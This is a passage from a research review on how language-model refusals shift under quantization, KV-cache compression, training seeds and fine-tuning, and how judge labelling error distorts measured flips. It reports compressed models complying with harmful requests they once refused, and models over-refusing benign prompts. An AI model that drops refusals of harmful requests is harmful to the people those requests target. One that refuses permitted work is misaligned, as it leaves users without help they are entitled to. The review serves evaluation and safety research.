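Kadadekar found that versions that refused less often also tended to lose the standard openings that many refusals share. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) uses the loss of these openings as a warning sign. It combines four features of a version's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals are spread over the openings, and their average length.

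RTSI = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, which gave an index of 0.43.

With a threshold of 0.10, the index flagged all ten versions in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 versions overall. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out each version in turn and recalculated the weights. The share of distinct openings alone flagged nine of the ten. But the index's features and threshold came from the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new models, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating it for each new set-up.

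Measurements inside the models were less useful, because the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every compressed version tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

The index saves less work than it might seem to. To calculate it, an operator has to collect both versions' replies to harmful requests, and could then have a judge count the lost refusals directly. The index could also miss a version that keeps its standard wording but refuses different requests.

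### Compressing the cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights at 16 bits, used greedy decoding and changed only the precision of the KV cache. The labelling model WildGuard classified the replies.

Xu and colleagues mainly measure the share of requests refused by a model with a 16-bit cache that it complies with after compression. They also define a flip rate over all requests, but their results tables print the same figures for both measures, so the figures can only safely be read as shares of earlier refusals. The table gives them for the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

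| Model | 8-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
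| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (46.7B) | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

At 8 bits the models kept nearly all their refusals, and at 2 bits each lost at least half. Between those levels, the result depended on the model. Some of the largest losses came from models that compression had plainly broken. Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.5 to about 45,000 at 4 bits, which any quality test would detect. Mistral 7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, yet it complied with 15.2% of the requests it had refused before compression. Human labels on a sample of replies gave almost the same figure, 15.5%.

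Outliers of the kind in the rounding example explain part of the damage. At 2 bits, Gemma 2 9B lost 91.8% of its refusals when all the numbers stored for a token in a given layer shared one rounding step, but only 2.7% when each group of 64 numbers had its own. The damage can also start in a single layer. When Xu and colleagues rounded only the first of Qwen 2.5 7B's 28 layers to 3 bits, the model complied with 82.9% of the requests it had previously refused.

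All of these tests simulated the rounding, but Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen 2.5 7B in vLLM with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Of 99 requests the model had refused earlier, it complied with seven under one format and 30 under the other. An operator who knows only that the cache uses 8 bits therefore can't tell how many refusals to expect.

### Conflict behind a stable total

A higher overall refusal rate can hide new compliance with harmful requests. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B's cache from 16 bits to 3 raised its refusal rate on the 320 harmful requests in HarmBench from 65.3% to 76.6%, but the compressed version complied with 12.0% of the requests the original had refused.

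The published percentages are precise enough to calculate the number of refusals lost and gained. In the table, the conflict column shows the total of the two as a share of all requests in the test, and the last column compares perplexity with that of the 16-bit cache.

| Model and cache | Test | Refusals before and after | Lost | Gained | Conflict | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4-bit | AdvBench | 378, 378 | 40 | 40 | 15.4% | × 1.1 |
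| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | AdvBench | 328, 322 | 50 | 44 | 18.1% | × 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3-bit | HarmBench | 209, 245 | 25 | 61 | 26.9% | × 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B, 3-bit | HarmBench | 203, 250 | 5 | 52 | 17.8% | × 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit | AdvBench | 515, 52 | 465 | 2 | 89.8% | × 6,900 |

The conflicts split into a shift in the total and flips that cancel out:

conflicts = |gained − lost| + 2 × min(gained, lost)

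Nearly all the conflict in Qwen 2.5 7B is a systematic loss of refusals, while most of it in Mistral Small 24B is a systematic gain. Mixtral 8x7B refuses the same number of requests after compression as before, but 40 requests are newly refused and 40 are newly answered. In Mistral 7B, 88 of the 94 conflicts cancel out. These last two models are the clearest cases of nearly equivalent versions in conflict, because their perplexity also stayed close to the original's.

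Llama 3.1 8B showed a net shift of 36 requests and another 50 flips that cancelled out, but its perplexity rose almost fivefold, so it is a weak example of an equivalent model. Its extra refusals also don't reflect better judgement. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, it refused 7.6% with the original cache and 30.4% with the cache compressed to 3 bits.

If rounding acts like unsystematic noise, it should cause flips in both directions. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. When the top two tokens were close, the alteration reduced the leading token's advantage about as often as it increased it (the median share of reductions was 50.4%). The test texts were mathematics problems, knowledge questions and encyclopedia articles, so the finding may not apply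 to refusals.

If it does carry over, the choice of test can make unsystematic noise look like a loss of safety. A model that already refuses 99% of the harmful requests can gain almost no refusals, so most of its flips must be lost refusals. Some flips may also have causes other than compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study that counts only the flips beyond those caused by changes of serving software, restarts and batching. Xu and colleagues don't make this correction.

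Each conflict figure in the table compares the original with one alternative. For Mistral 7B on AdvBench, conflict is 3.7% with an 8-bit cache, 18.1% at 4 bits and 21.9% at 3 bits. If all three count as competing models, discrepancy is the largest of these figures, 21.9%. If the operator excludes the 3-bit version because its perplexity is 35% higher, discrepancy falls to 18.1%.

Ambiguity across the three versions is between 21.9% and 43.7%. It is lowest if the 8-bit and 4-bit versions conflict with the original only on requests where the 3-bit version also does, and highest if each version conflicts on different requests. Kadadekar's figures are net changes in the refusal total, so they give only a lower bound on conflict. A net loss of 12 points means the two versions conflict on at least 12% of requests, but the true share could be much higher because flips in opposite directions cancel.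 An operator who retests a compressed model can measure ambiguity only by keeping the label of every request under every version.

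## Training randomness: the same recipe, different refusals

Quantization alters an existing set of weights, while training a model again from scratch with the same data and method produces a different set that usually does about as well on standard tests. Chang and colleagues compared the refusals of such retrained models and knew of no earlier study that had done this for complete pretraining runs. All of their models have one billion parameters or fewer.

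### What a seed fixes

A new post-training seed changes only the order of the examples, because post-training starts from the weights that pretraining produced. A new pretraining seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the text, and the software corrects the weights slightly after each batch.

Two runs with different pretraining seeds start from different weights and receive different corrections at every step. They can end with very different weights because many different sets of weights predict text about equally well. For the recipes that Chang and colleagues studied, the average score on ten benchmarks varied between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points, so these runs are competing models by the usual tests.

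Reusing the seed does not reproduce the weights. Some of the programs that compute corrections during training add numbers in whatever order parallel calculations finish, and the order affects rounding. These rounding differences slightly change the weights, which changes the next correction. Chang and colleagues trained three short copies of one run with the same seed, code and settings. The copies' weights differed by about 2.5 parts per million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. When they repeated a full run of 69,369 steps, the repeat ended 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed does.

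### 150 models from 25 recipes

Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, DataDecide has three one-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens, that differ only in the pretraining seed. The researchers post-trained each base model twice, changing only the seed, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

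Each model answered every prompt 20 times at temperature 1.0, and WildGuard labelled the replies. The main test contains 3,212 harmful prompts that models often fail to refuse. Another 1,240 prompts are plainly worded harmful requests, and a further 1,774 are benign, many of them from tests designed to provoke over-refusal. The table gives the correlation between two models' per-prompt non-refusal rates, corrected for sampling noise.

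| What differs between the two models | Hard harmful prompts | Plain harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 | 0.861 | 0.844 |

On the hard prompts, a new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and new pretraining data lowers it by only another 0.032. The order of the three rows was the same in all 25 recipes. Pairs of models that shared a pretraining run all correlated at 0.966 or more, and pairs from two runs of one recipe all correlated at 0.857 or less.

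Part of the 0.811 correlation reflects how hard each prompt is for models in general. On the prompts where Chang and colleagues could subtract this shared difficulty, the three correlations were 0.946, 0.421 and 0.365. The subtraction leaves each model's particular pattern of refusals. Two models from the same run share almost all of this pattern, while two from different runs share less than half.

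The refusal rate for a single request differs moderately between runs. Chang and colleagues' figures for their main recipe imply a typical difference of about 21 percentage points between two runs and about 6 points between two post-training seeds. Complete reversals, in which one model refuses at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, are rare. Two models from different runs of one recipe showed them on about 0.2% of the hard prompts, or roughly seven prompts per pair. Among models that shared a run, there was one reversal in 240,825 comparisons.

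At temperature 1.0, sampling causes more disagreement than the choice of training run. The same figures imply that two replies from one model would conflict on about 27% of the hard prompts, while one reply from each of two runs would conflict on about 31%. A user who asks again gets a new sample, but from the same run.

Each pretraining run leaves a pattern stable enough to identify the run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took the model post-trained with the second seed and looked for its best match among the 75 models post-trained with the first seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar method identified the data recipe for 24 of 50 models.

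The safety examples used in post-training matter more than either the pretraining run or the pretraining text. Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of post-training with others from public sources. Models that received the new examples showed the earlier pattern, with a correlation of 0.966 for a shared pretraining run and 0.788 for different runs. But two models from the same run correlated at only 0.558 if one had received the old examples and the other the new, far below the 0.811 for models from different runs with the same safety examples.

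The two sets of examples taught somewhat different policies, since the original included 10,087 refusals of benign prompts and the replacement included none. A developer can give reasons for such a change and inspect the examples behind it. A new pretraining run also changes which requests a model refuses, but nobody chooses those changes.

### Repeating a run with its own seed

The comparison of runs does not show whether the seed itself determines which requests a model refuses. If it does, two runs with the same seed should agree about as well as two models from the same run. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, on their own hardware, and post-trained each copy four times.

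The three pairs among the original and the two repeats had correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, an average of 0.844. In the same recipe, models that shared a run averaged 0.985, and models from runs with different seeds averaged 0.814. Reusing the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between these two averages.

Two further runs separated the seed's effect on starting weights from its effect on text order. One used the original's starting weights with another run's text order, and the other used the original's text order with that other run's starting weights. Models that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only the text order. Models in this comparison that shared neither correlated at 0.823, so sharing only one had no detectable effect.

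Even the small advantage of a shared seed is uncertain. The gap between 0.814 and 0.844 is smaller than the spread among the three ordinary pairs of runs in this recipe, which ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. The advantage disappeared on benign prompts, where the average was 0.819 for a shared seed and 0.851 for different seeds.

Post-training is far easier to repeat than pretraining. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base weights and with the same seeds, but split the work across GPUs differently. The originals and the repeats correlated at 0.9999. A developer who keeps the base weights can therefore reproduce nearly the same refusals, but the data, code and pretraining seed alone are not enough.

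### How often a model refuses and which requests it refuses

The twelve models that Chang and colleagues made from their main recipe show how models can refuse the same number of requests but not the same ones. The table gives refusal rates for the three pretraining runs, each averaged over four post-training seeds.

| Pretraining run | Hard harmful prompts | Plain harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
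|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 76.4% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 72.9% | 32.2% |

On the hard prompts, the three runs' refusal rates are within one percentage point of each other, but the runs refuse noticeably different requests. On benign prompts, run 1's refusal rate is 11 percentage points higher than run 2's, although the two had the same data and post-training, and similar benchmark scores. These rates depend on WildGuard's labels, which miss many refusals on the hard prompts.

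Chang and colleagues split the variance in overall non-refusal rates across all 150 models by source. On the hard prompts, the data recipe accounts for 49%, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The next table shows each factor's effect on the overall rate, as a standard deviation in percentage points, and its effect on which prompts a model refuses.

| What changes | Typical shift in the overall rate | Drop in correlation |
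|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 2.1 points | 0.016 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 points | 0.173 |
| Data recipe | 3.5 points | 0.032 |

The two columns differ because an overall rate averages over thousands of prompts. Suppose a new run raised or lowered the refusal rate on every prompt by about 21 points, independently of the others. Most of the changes would cancel, and the average over 3,212 prompts would move by only 21/√3,212, or about 0.4 points. Changing every prompt's rate by the same small amount, in the same direction, would move the average by that amount but leave the correlation unchanged.

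Changing the post-training seed makes the model slightly more or less willing to refuse in general, but hardly changes how prompts rank by likelihood of refusal. A new pretraining run shifts the model's general willingness to refuse by a similar amount and also changes which prompts it refuses. New pretraining data adds the largest general shift but changes the ranking little further.

The variance shares are much less certain than the correlations. With only 25 recipes, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 70% for the recipe's share and from 16% to 59% for the run's share. Labels from a second model, Qwen3Guard, reversed the order of the two shares, giving 23% for the recipe and 49% for the run. On benign prompts, the pretraining run accounts for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. The data recipe may therefore be the main influence on how often these models refuse harmful requests,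 but over-refusal seems to depend more on chance in pretraining.

This matters to anyone who compares training data by testing one model from each recipe. If an evaluator trains n base models and post-trains each with m seeds, the standard error of the recipe's average rate is

standard error = √( σ²(run)/n + σ²(post)/(n × m) )

Given the standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points, judging a recipe by a single model gives an error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the typical difference between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared recipes using one model each, the order disagreed with the averages of all six models in 23.4% of cases. Using four post-training seeds on one base model reduces the error only to 2.9 points, because it doesn't average out the variation between base models. Using two base models with one seed each reduces the error to 2.4 points, and using three reduces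 it to 2.0.

### The last text before post-training

Two base models can also behave alike at one stage of training and differently at the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, and continued its pretraining in six branches. Each branch used 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One used ordinary web text, and another used safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. All six then went through the same two stages of post-training.

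After the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The second stage, direct preference optimization on general helpfulness data, lowered refusal rates in every branch, but by different amounts. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. On one of the sets, it fell by 51.9 points in the web branch and 35.7 points in the safety branch.

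The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both branches learned the task equally well, answering about 59% of problems correctly, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Neither version of the second stage concerned safety, so the drop in refusals was a side effect.

The order of the training text also mattered. Two branches trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one test, refusal fell by 25.2 points in the branch that trained on the safety text last and by 44.2 points in the branch that trained on it first.

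A developer who checked the two branches after supervised fine-tuning would have treated them as interchangeable. An equivalence test therefore covers only the stage at which someone runs it, and a routine update can bring out a conflict that the test could not detect. The branches began the second stage with almost equal refusal rates and ended it roughly seven points apart, so they must conflict on at least about 7% of requests. Lu and colleagues did not report how often the branches agreed on individual requests.

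Lu and colleagues chose the text for each branch, so the difference between branches is not random in the way that a seed is. In ordinary development, the difference may be close to arbitrary, because a team that picks its last batch of pretraining text to improve general ability has probably not considered how many refusals will survive a later update.

The effect also depends on how large the last window is compared with everything before it. The safety text prevented 9.1 points of loss when the model had been trained on 49 billion tokens beforehand, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Current models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a window of 500 million would probably make little difference. Many developers reserve a much larger share of pretraining for selected text at the end, but nobody has yet tested how that affects refusals in a large model.

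### Fine-tuning seeds

Many companies fine-tune an existing model on their own examples rather than pretraining one. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seed matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two sets of harmless instructions and repeated each run with five seeds. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled, which they call the harmfulness score.

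Fine-tuning raised the score in every case. The widest gap between seeds was for Llama 3.2 1B after four passes through one of the datasets. It scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, so the two resulting models must conflict on at least 9% of the requests, or about 40 of the 440.

The seed may not explain all of that gap. Fraser and colleagues appear to have measured it at temperature 0.7, so random sampling also contributed. With 440 requests and scores in this range, sampling alone can give each score a standard deviation of up to two points. Even if the five models were identical, their highest and lowest scores would then differ by up to 4.6 points on average. The nine-point gap is also the largest in at least twenty comparisons, so it is probably large partly by luck.

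López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, report differences between seeds that are easier to separate from sampling noise. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They ran the training with two seeds on each of three versions of the data and compared the results after each of up to twelve passes. The table gives the largest difference between the two seeds on each measure. The last column is an upper limit, calculated from the number of prompts, on the standard deviation of such a difference from sampling alone.

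| Measure | Prompts | Largest difference between seeds | Sampling noise, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous | 250 | 8.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Over-refusal on benign political prompts | 1,539 | 6.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Refusal of political manipulation | 6,000 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Refusal of harmful prompts paired with the benign ones | 1,539 | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |

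López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that over-refusal was the least stable measure. The eight-point difference on XSTest is weak evidence for this, because it amounts to only 20 prompts and the largest of 35 comparisons could reach that size by chance. The 6.5-point difference on benign political prompts is more than three times the noise limit, so the seed very probably changed how often the model over-refused. Chang and colleagues' variance split also suggests that over-refusal is especially sensitive to chance, although in their study the cause was the pretraining run.

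Two seeds are too few to estimate how large the variation usually is, and López-Ávila and colleagues present their comparison only as a sensitivity check. Their changes to the data had far larger effects. Adding benign political examples, for instance, cut over-refusal on the 1,539 benign prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. A developer can therefore trust a large improvement from a single training run, but not a difference of a few points.

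### From small models to commercial ones

Among these experiments, only the one by Fraser and colleagues includes a commercial model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with five seeds through the company's interface. Unlike the open models, GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning, but its scores varied widely between seeds at both temperatures. The interface ran its own safety checks, and OpenAI did not disclose the training method, so the cause of the variation is unclear.

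No comparable evidence exists for pretraining runs of large models, mainly because pretraining is expensive. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain one of their one-billion-parameter models and about 30 to post-train it. They cite another group's pretraining runs for 7-billion-parameter models, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on an older type of GPU. A leading commercial model costs far more to train, and its provider has little commercial reason to train it twice.

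The three model sizes Chang and colleagues tested show no trend that would support a forecast. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, which could suggest that larger models agree more. But when the researchers counted harmful replies instead of non-refusals, the drop rose from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest.

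Runs of a large commercial model may conflict less, for two reasons. First, Chang and colleagues' models refused only 70–78% of plainly harmful requests, which leaves more room for conflict than in a model that refuses nearly everything it should. Second, commercial developers post-train their models much more heavily. Changing the safety examples altered refusals more than changing the run did, so longer safety training might override more of the effects of pretraining.

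Heavier post-training could also preserve the differences. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same preference data, generated partly by another model. Many developers instead build such data from the replies of the model they are training, so a tendency that arose by chance in pretraining could shape the examples the model learns from next. The study also left out reinforcement learning, which in Lu and colleagues' experiment widened the gap between branches that had looked alike.

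The pretraining run may not have the greater influence for other kinds of models or tasks. Chang and colleagues point to earlier work on BERT, a family of language models from 2018 that developers fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying text. In that work, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement than changing the fine-tuning seed.

Users of a commercial model rarely encounter two pretraining runs of the same recipe, because a provider usually pretrains once and builds several versions on the result. If Chang and colleagues' findings carry over, versions that differ only in the post-training seed would refuse almost the same requests, with overall refusal rates a couple of percentage points apart. Any refusal tendencies that arose by chance in pretraining would then reach every user and could persist through later updates. Repeating a request would not reveal that they arose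 by chance, because every reply would come from a model built on the same pretraining run.

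## How much of the measured conflict is labelling error

The conflicts between training runs, like most of the conflicts described so far, are differences between labels. A judge labels each model's response by applying a rubric, the written rule for what counts as a refusal. The judge may be another model, a person or a list of keywords. The judge creates a false flip when it gives different labels to two replies that do the same thing, and hides a real flip when it gives a refusal and an answer the same label.

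Keyword matching can both create false conflicts and hide real ones. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models and settled their disagreements by discussion. A list of 31 stock phrases such as "I cannot" missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in other words. If one configuration refuses with a stock phrase and another refuses indirectly, keyword matching records a conflict that didn't happen. If one refuses indirectly and the other helps, it counts both replies as answers and misses the conflict.

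Model judges do better but still make mistakes. A judge trained for the task matched the human labels on 90% of the same 200 replies, and the judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* matched them on 95 of 100. Small error rates matter because each extra draw gives the judge another chance to err. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about attacks that try many times. If a model always refuses a request and the judge independently mislabels 2% of refusals, the request will appear to flip in about 10% of tests with five draws and about 33% of tests with twenty.

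A judge tends to repeat its mistake on near-identical replies, so its errors are not independent. Its accuracy on single replies is therefore a poor predictor of the number of false flips.

### Two hedged replies

Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords. In one run, the model declines but adds that such emails usually create a sense of urgency. In another, it declines but adds that they create urgency by threatening to close the account within 24 hours. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts such a reply as compliance only if its general principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. One judge could reasonably decide that only the 24-hour threat is concrete enough, and the request would count as flipped. Another judge could call both replies refusals and record no flip.

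Two rubrics can also label the same reply differently. If a model prints a warning and then writes the whole email, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts the reply as compliance, but *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts it as a partial refusal. If the next run writes the email without the warning, the label changes only under the second rubric.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured how a rubric's strictness affects judges that decide whether an AI agent acted safely. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.

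### Two judges on the same replies

Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| | Claude: refuse | Claude: partial | Claude: comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: refuse | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 |
| Llama: partial | 197 | 1,842 | 558 |
| Llama: comply | 6 | 532 | 1,417 |

The judges agreed on 89.1% of replies. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because both judges label most replies as refusals. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

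κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Llama judge labelled 87.0% of replies as refusals and the Claude judge 80.4%. If both had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on "refuse" for 69.9% of replies. Including the other two labels brings chance agreement to 71.2%. Observed agreement was 89.1%, so kappa is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

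The same percentage agreement can give a very different kappa, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. In Kadadekar's compression study, a second judge relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 89.9%, for a kappa of 0.873. The labels covered several tasks, including tests of truthfulness and bias, which lowered chance agreement to about 20%. All ten flagged versions stayed flagged under the second judge's labels, but no person checked either judge's work.

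When Larsen's judges disagreed, Claude chose the label closer to compliance 81% of the time. This changed the measured conflict as well as the refusal rate. On the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with the Claude judge.

When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the flip rate across the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Most of the flips therefore don't depend on labels that these two judges dispute. But Larsen warns that the 9.3-point drop is not an estimate of judge error. The judges are most likely to disagree about borderline replies, so the filter removes some real variation in the models' behaviour. It also leaves fewer replies per request, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

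The filter also keeps any mistake that both judges make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared safety judges with human labels on 6,642 replies and found that the judges nearly all agreed on some kinds of request and were usually wrong about them. An automatic judge had already flagged all of these replies as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, so the sample contains unusually many hard cases.

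### Two labels or three

Larsen's flip rate is 24.9% when refusal, partial answer and compliance are separate labels. It falls to 17.8% when partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% when they count as refusals. Counting partial answers as refusals removes the flips in requests that received only refusals and partial answers, so these make up 24.9 − 11.4 = 13.5% of all requests. Requests that received only partial answers and compliance make up 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1%, and the remaining 4.3% received both refusals and compliance.

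| Labels among a request's 20 replies | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Refusals and partial answers only | 13.5% |
| Partial and full answers only | 7.1% |
| At least one refusal and at least one full answer | 4.3% |

About one request in four flipped between configurations, but only about one in 23 received a clear refusal from one configuration and full help from another. The other flips involve partial answers, whose labels depend most on the rubric.

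Merging labels does not always make them more reliable. If partial answers count as refusals, the two judges' agreement on the replies in the earlier table rises to 94.2%, but kappa falls to 0.55. At least one judge labelled 3,453 replies as full compliance, but both did so for only 1,417. Counting partial answers as compliance instead raises kappa to 0.72, so these judges agree better on whether a model clearly refused than on whether it fully helped.

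### Identical replies with different labels

When two replies match character for character, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply all five times to 643 of Larsen's 876 requests, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels for one of those requests. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same reply all five times to only 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them (5.8%).

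At least nine of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore did not come from the model. The true number could be much higher, because this check covers only requests with five identical replies. If the 5.8% rate held for all 876 requests, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives one or two flips out of about 45. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models, so nobody knows how many of their flips at temperature 0 are real.

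Larsen ran the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the inconsistency. Setting a judge's temperature to 0 may not remove it. When Weng and colleagues repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of verdicts differed, depending on the judge. They subtract this baseline before they attribute a change to anything else:

excess flip rate = flip rate after a change − flip rate when nothing changes

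One judge, GPT-5.4-mini, changed 7–9% of its verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. On average, this was only 1.1 points above its baseline, the share of verdicts that changed when the policy wording stayed the same. Without the baseline, it would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the policy's exceptions to the front raised the share of changed verdicts to 9.1 points above its baseline. A study of refusals can measure its own baseline by having the judge label each reply twice.

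### Reading the replies behind the flips

In the hand check that lowered Kadadekar's batching flip rate to about 0.16%, one reviewer read 63 suspected flips and found that only 17 were real changes of behaviour. Batching therefore changes some refusals, but far fewer than were first suspected.

The 0.16% is less certain, since it rests on one person's judgement. The review also covered only cases with a suspected flip, so it could lower the estimate but not raise it. It would have missed any case where the scorer gave a refusal and an answer the same label.

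Kadadekar's extension to 15 models used automatic pattern matching without a comparable hand check. Its highest flip rate, 2.39%, may therefore include many refusals that were only reworded. Labelling error may also explain part of the strong correlation between how often a model's text changes and how often its refusals flip, since any reworded text could be mislabelled. The test of batch-invariant kernels doesn't have this problem, because those kernels left every text unchanged.

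### Errors that mostly go one way

In the training-run study, the judge WildGuard often mislabelled refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 400 replies from the 150 models by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels. After weighting the sample to represent all replies to these prompts, Chang and colleagues found a non-refusal rate of 29.7% using the hand labels and 54.9% using WildGuard's. WildGuard identified 97.7% of the real non-refusals, but only 52.8% of the replies it labelled as non-refusals actually were.

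Chang and colleagues therefore multiplied the judge's non-refusal rates by the share of its non-refusal labels that people confirmed, calculated separately for each of the two prompt sources. This lowered the mean non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278, so the models refused far more often than the original labels showed.

The correction adjusts the average but cannot identify which requests the judge mislabelled. It barely changes the gap in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that don't, from 0.173 to 0.168. This is weak evidence that the gap is real, because multiplying all of a model's rates by the same number leaves its correlations unchanged.

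A more direct test used human labels for 1,200 replies from four models built on two pretraining runs. The gap between the runs was 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same replies. The 95% interval for the human-labelled gap, 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero, so the judge did not create the whole gap. The judge may still have inflated it, because the interval for the difference between the two figures, −0.060 to 0.157, includes an inflation as large as the human-labelled gap.

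The human labels are also uncertain. The two labellers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 before they discussed their disagreements. In 152 cases, one labeller saw a refusal and the other saw harmless compliance, and in 145 of these the same labeller had chosen refusal. The gap was still positive when calculated from either person's labels alone (0.144 and 0.124).

These checks don't verify the other estimates from the same labels, such as the 27% chance that two replies from one model conflict on a hard prompt. The judge mistook refusals for compliance in about 26% of all replies in the audit, so the 27% estimate could be well off in either direction.

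Judge errors can also hide differences between configurations. Let s be the share of real refusals that the judge labels correctly, and t the share of real answers. If two configurations refuse a request with probabilities p and q, the measured difference is

measured difference = (s + t − 1) × (p − q)

With the keyword list from *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, s is 0.564 and t is 0.962, so a real difference of 30 points would appear as about 16. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and t from replies labelled by both people and the judge, and these values can then be used to estimate the real difference from the measured one.

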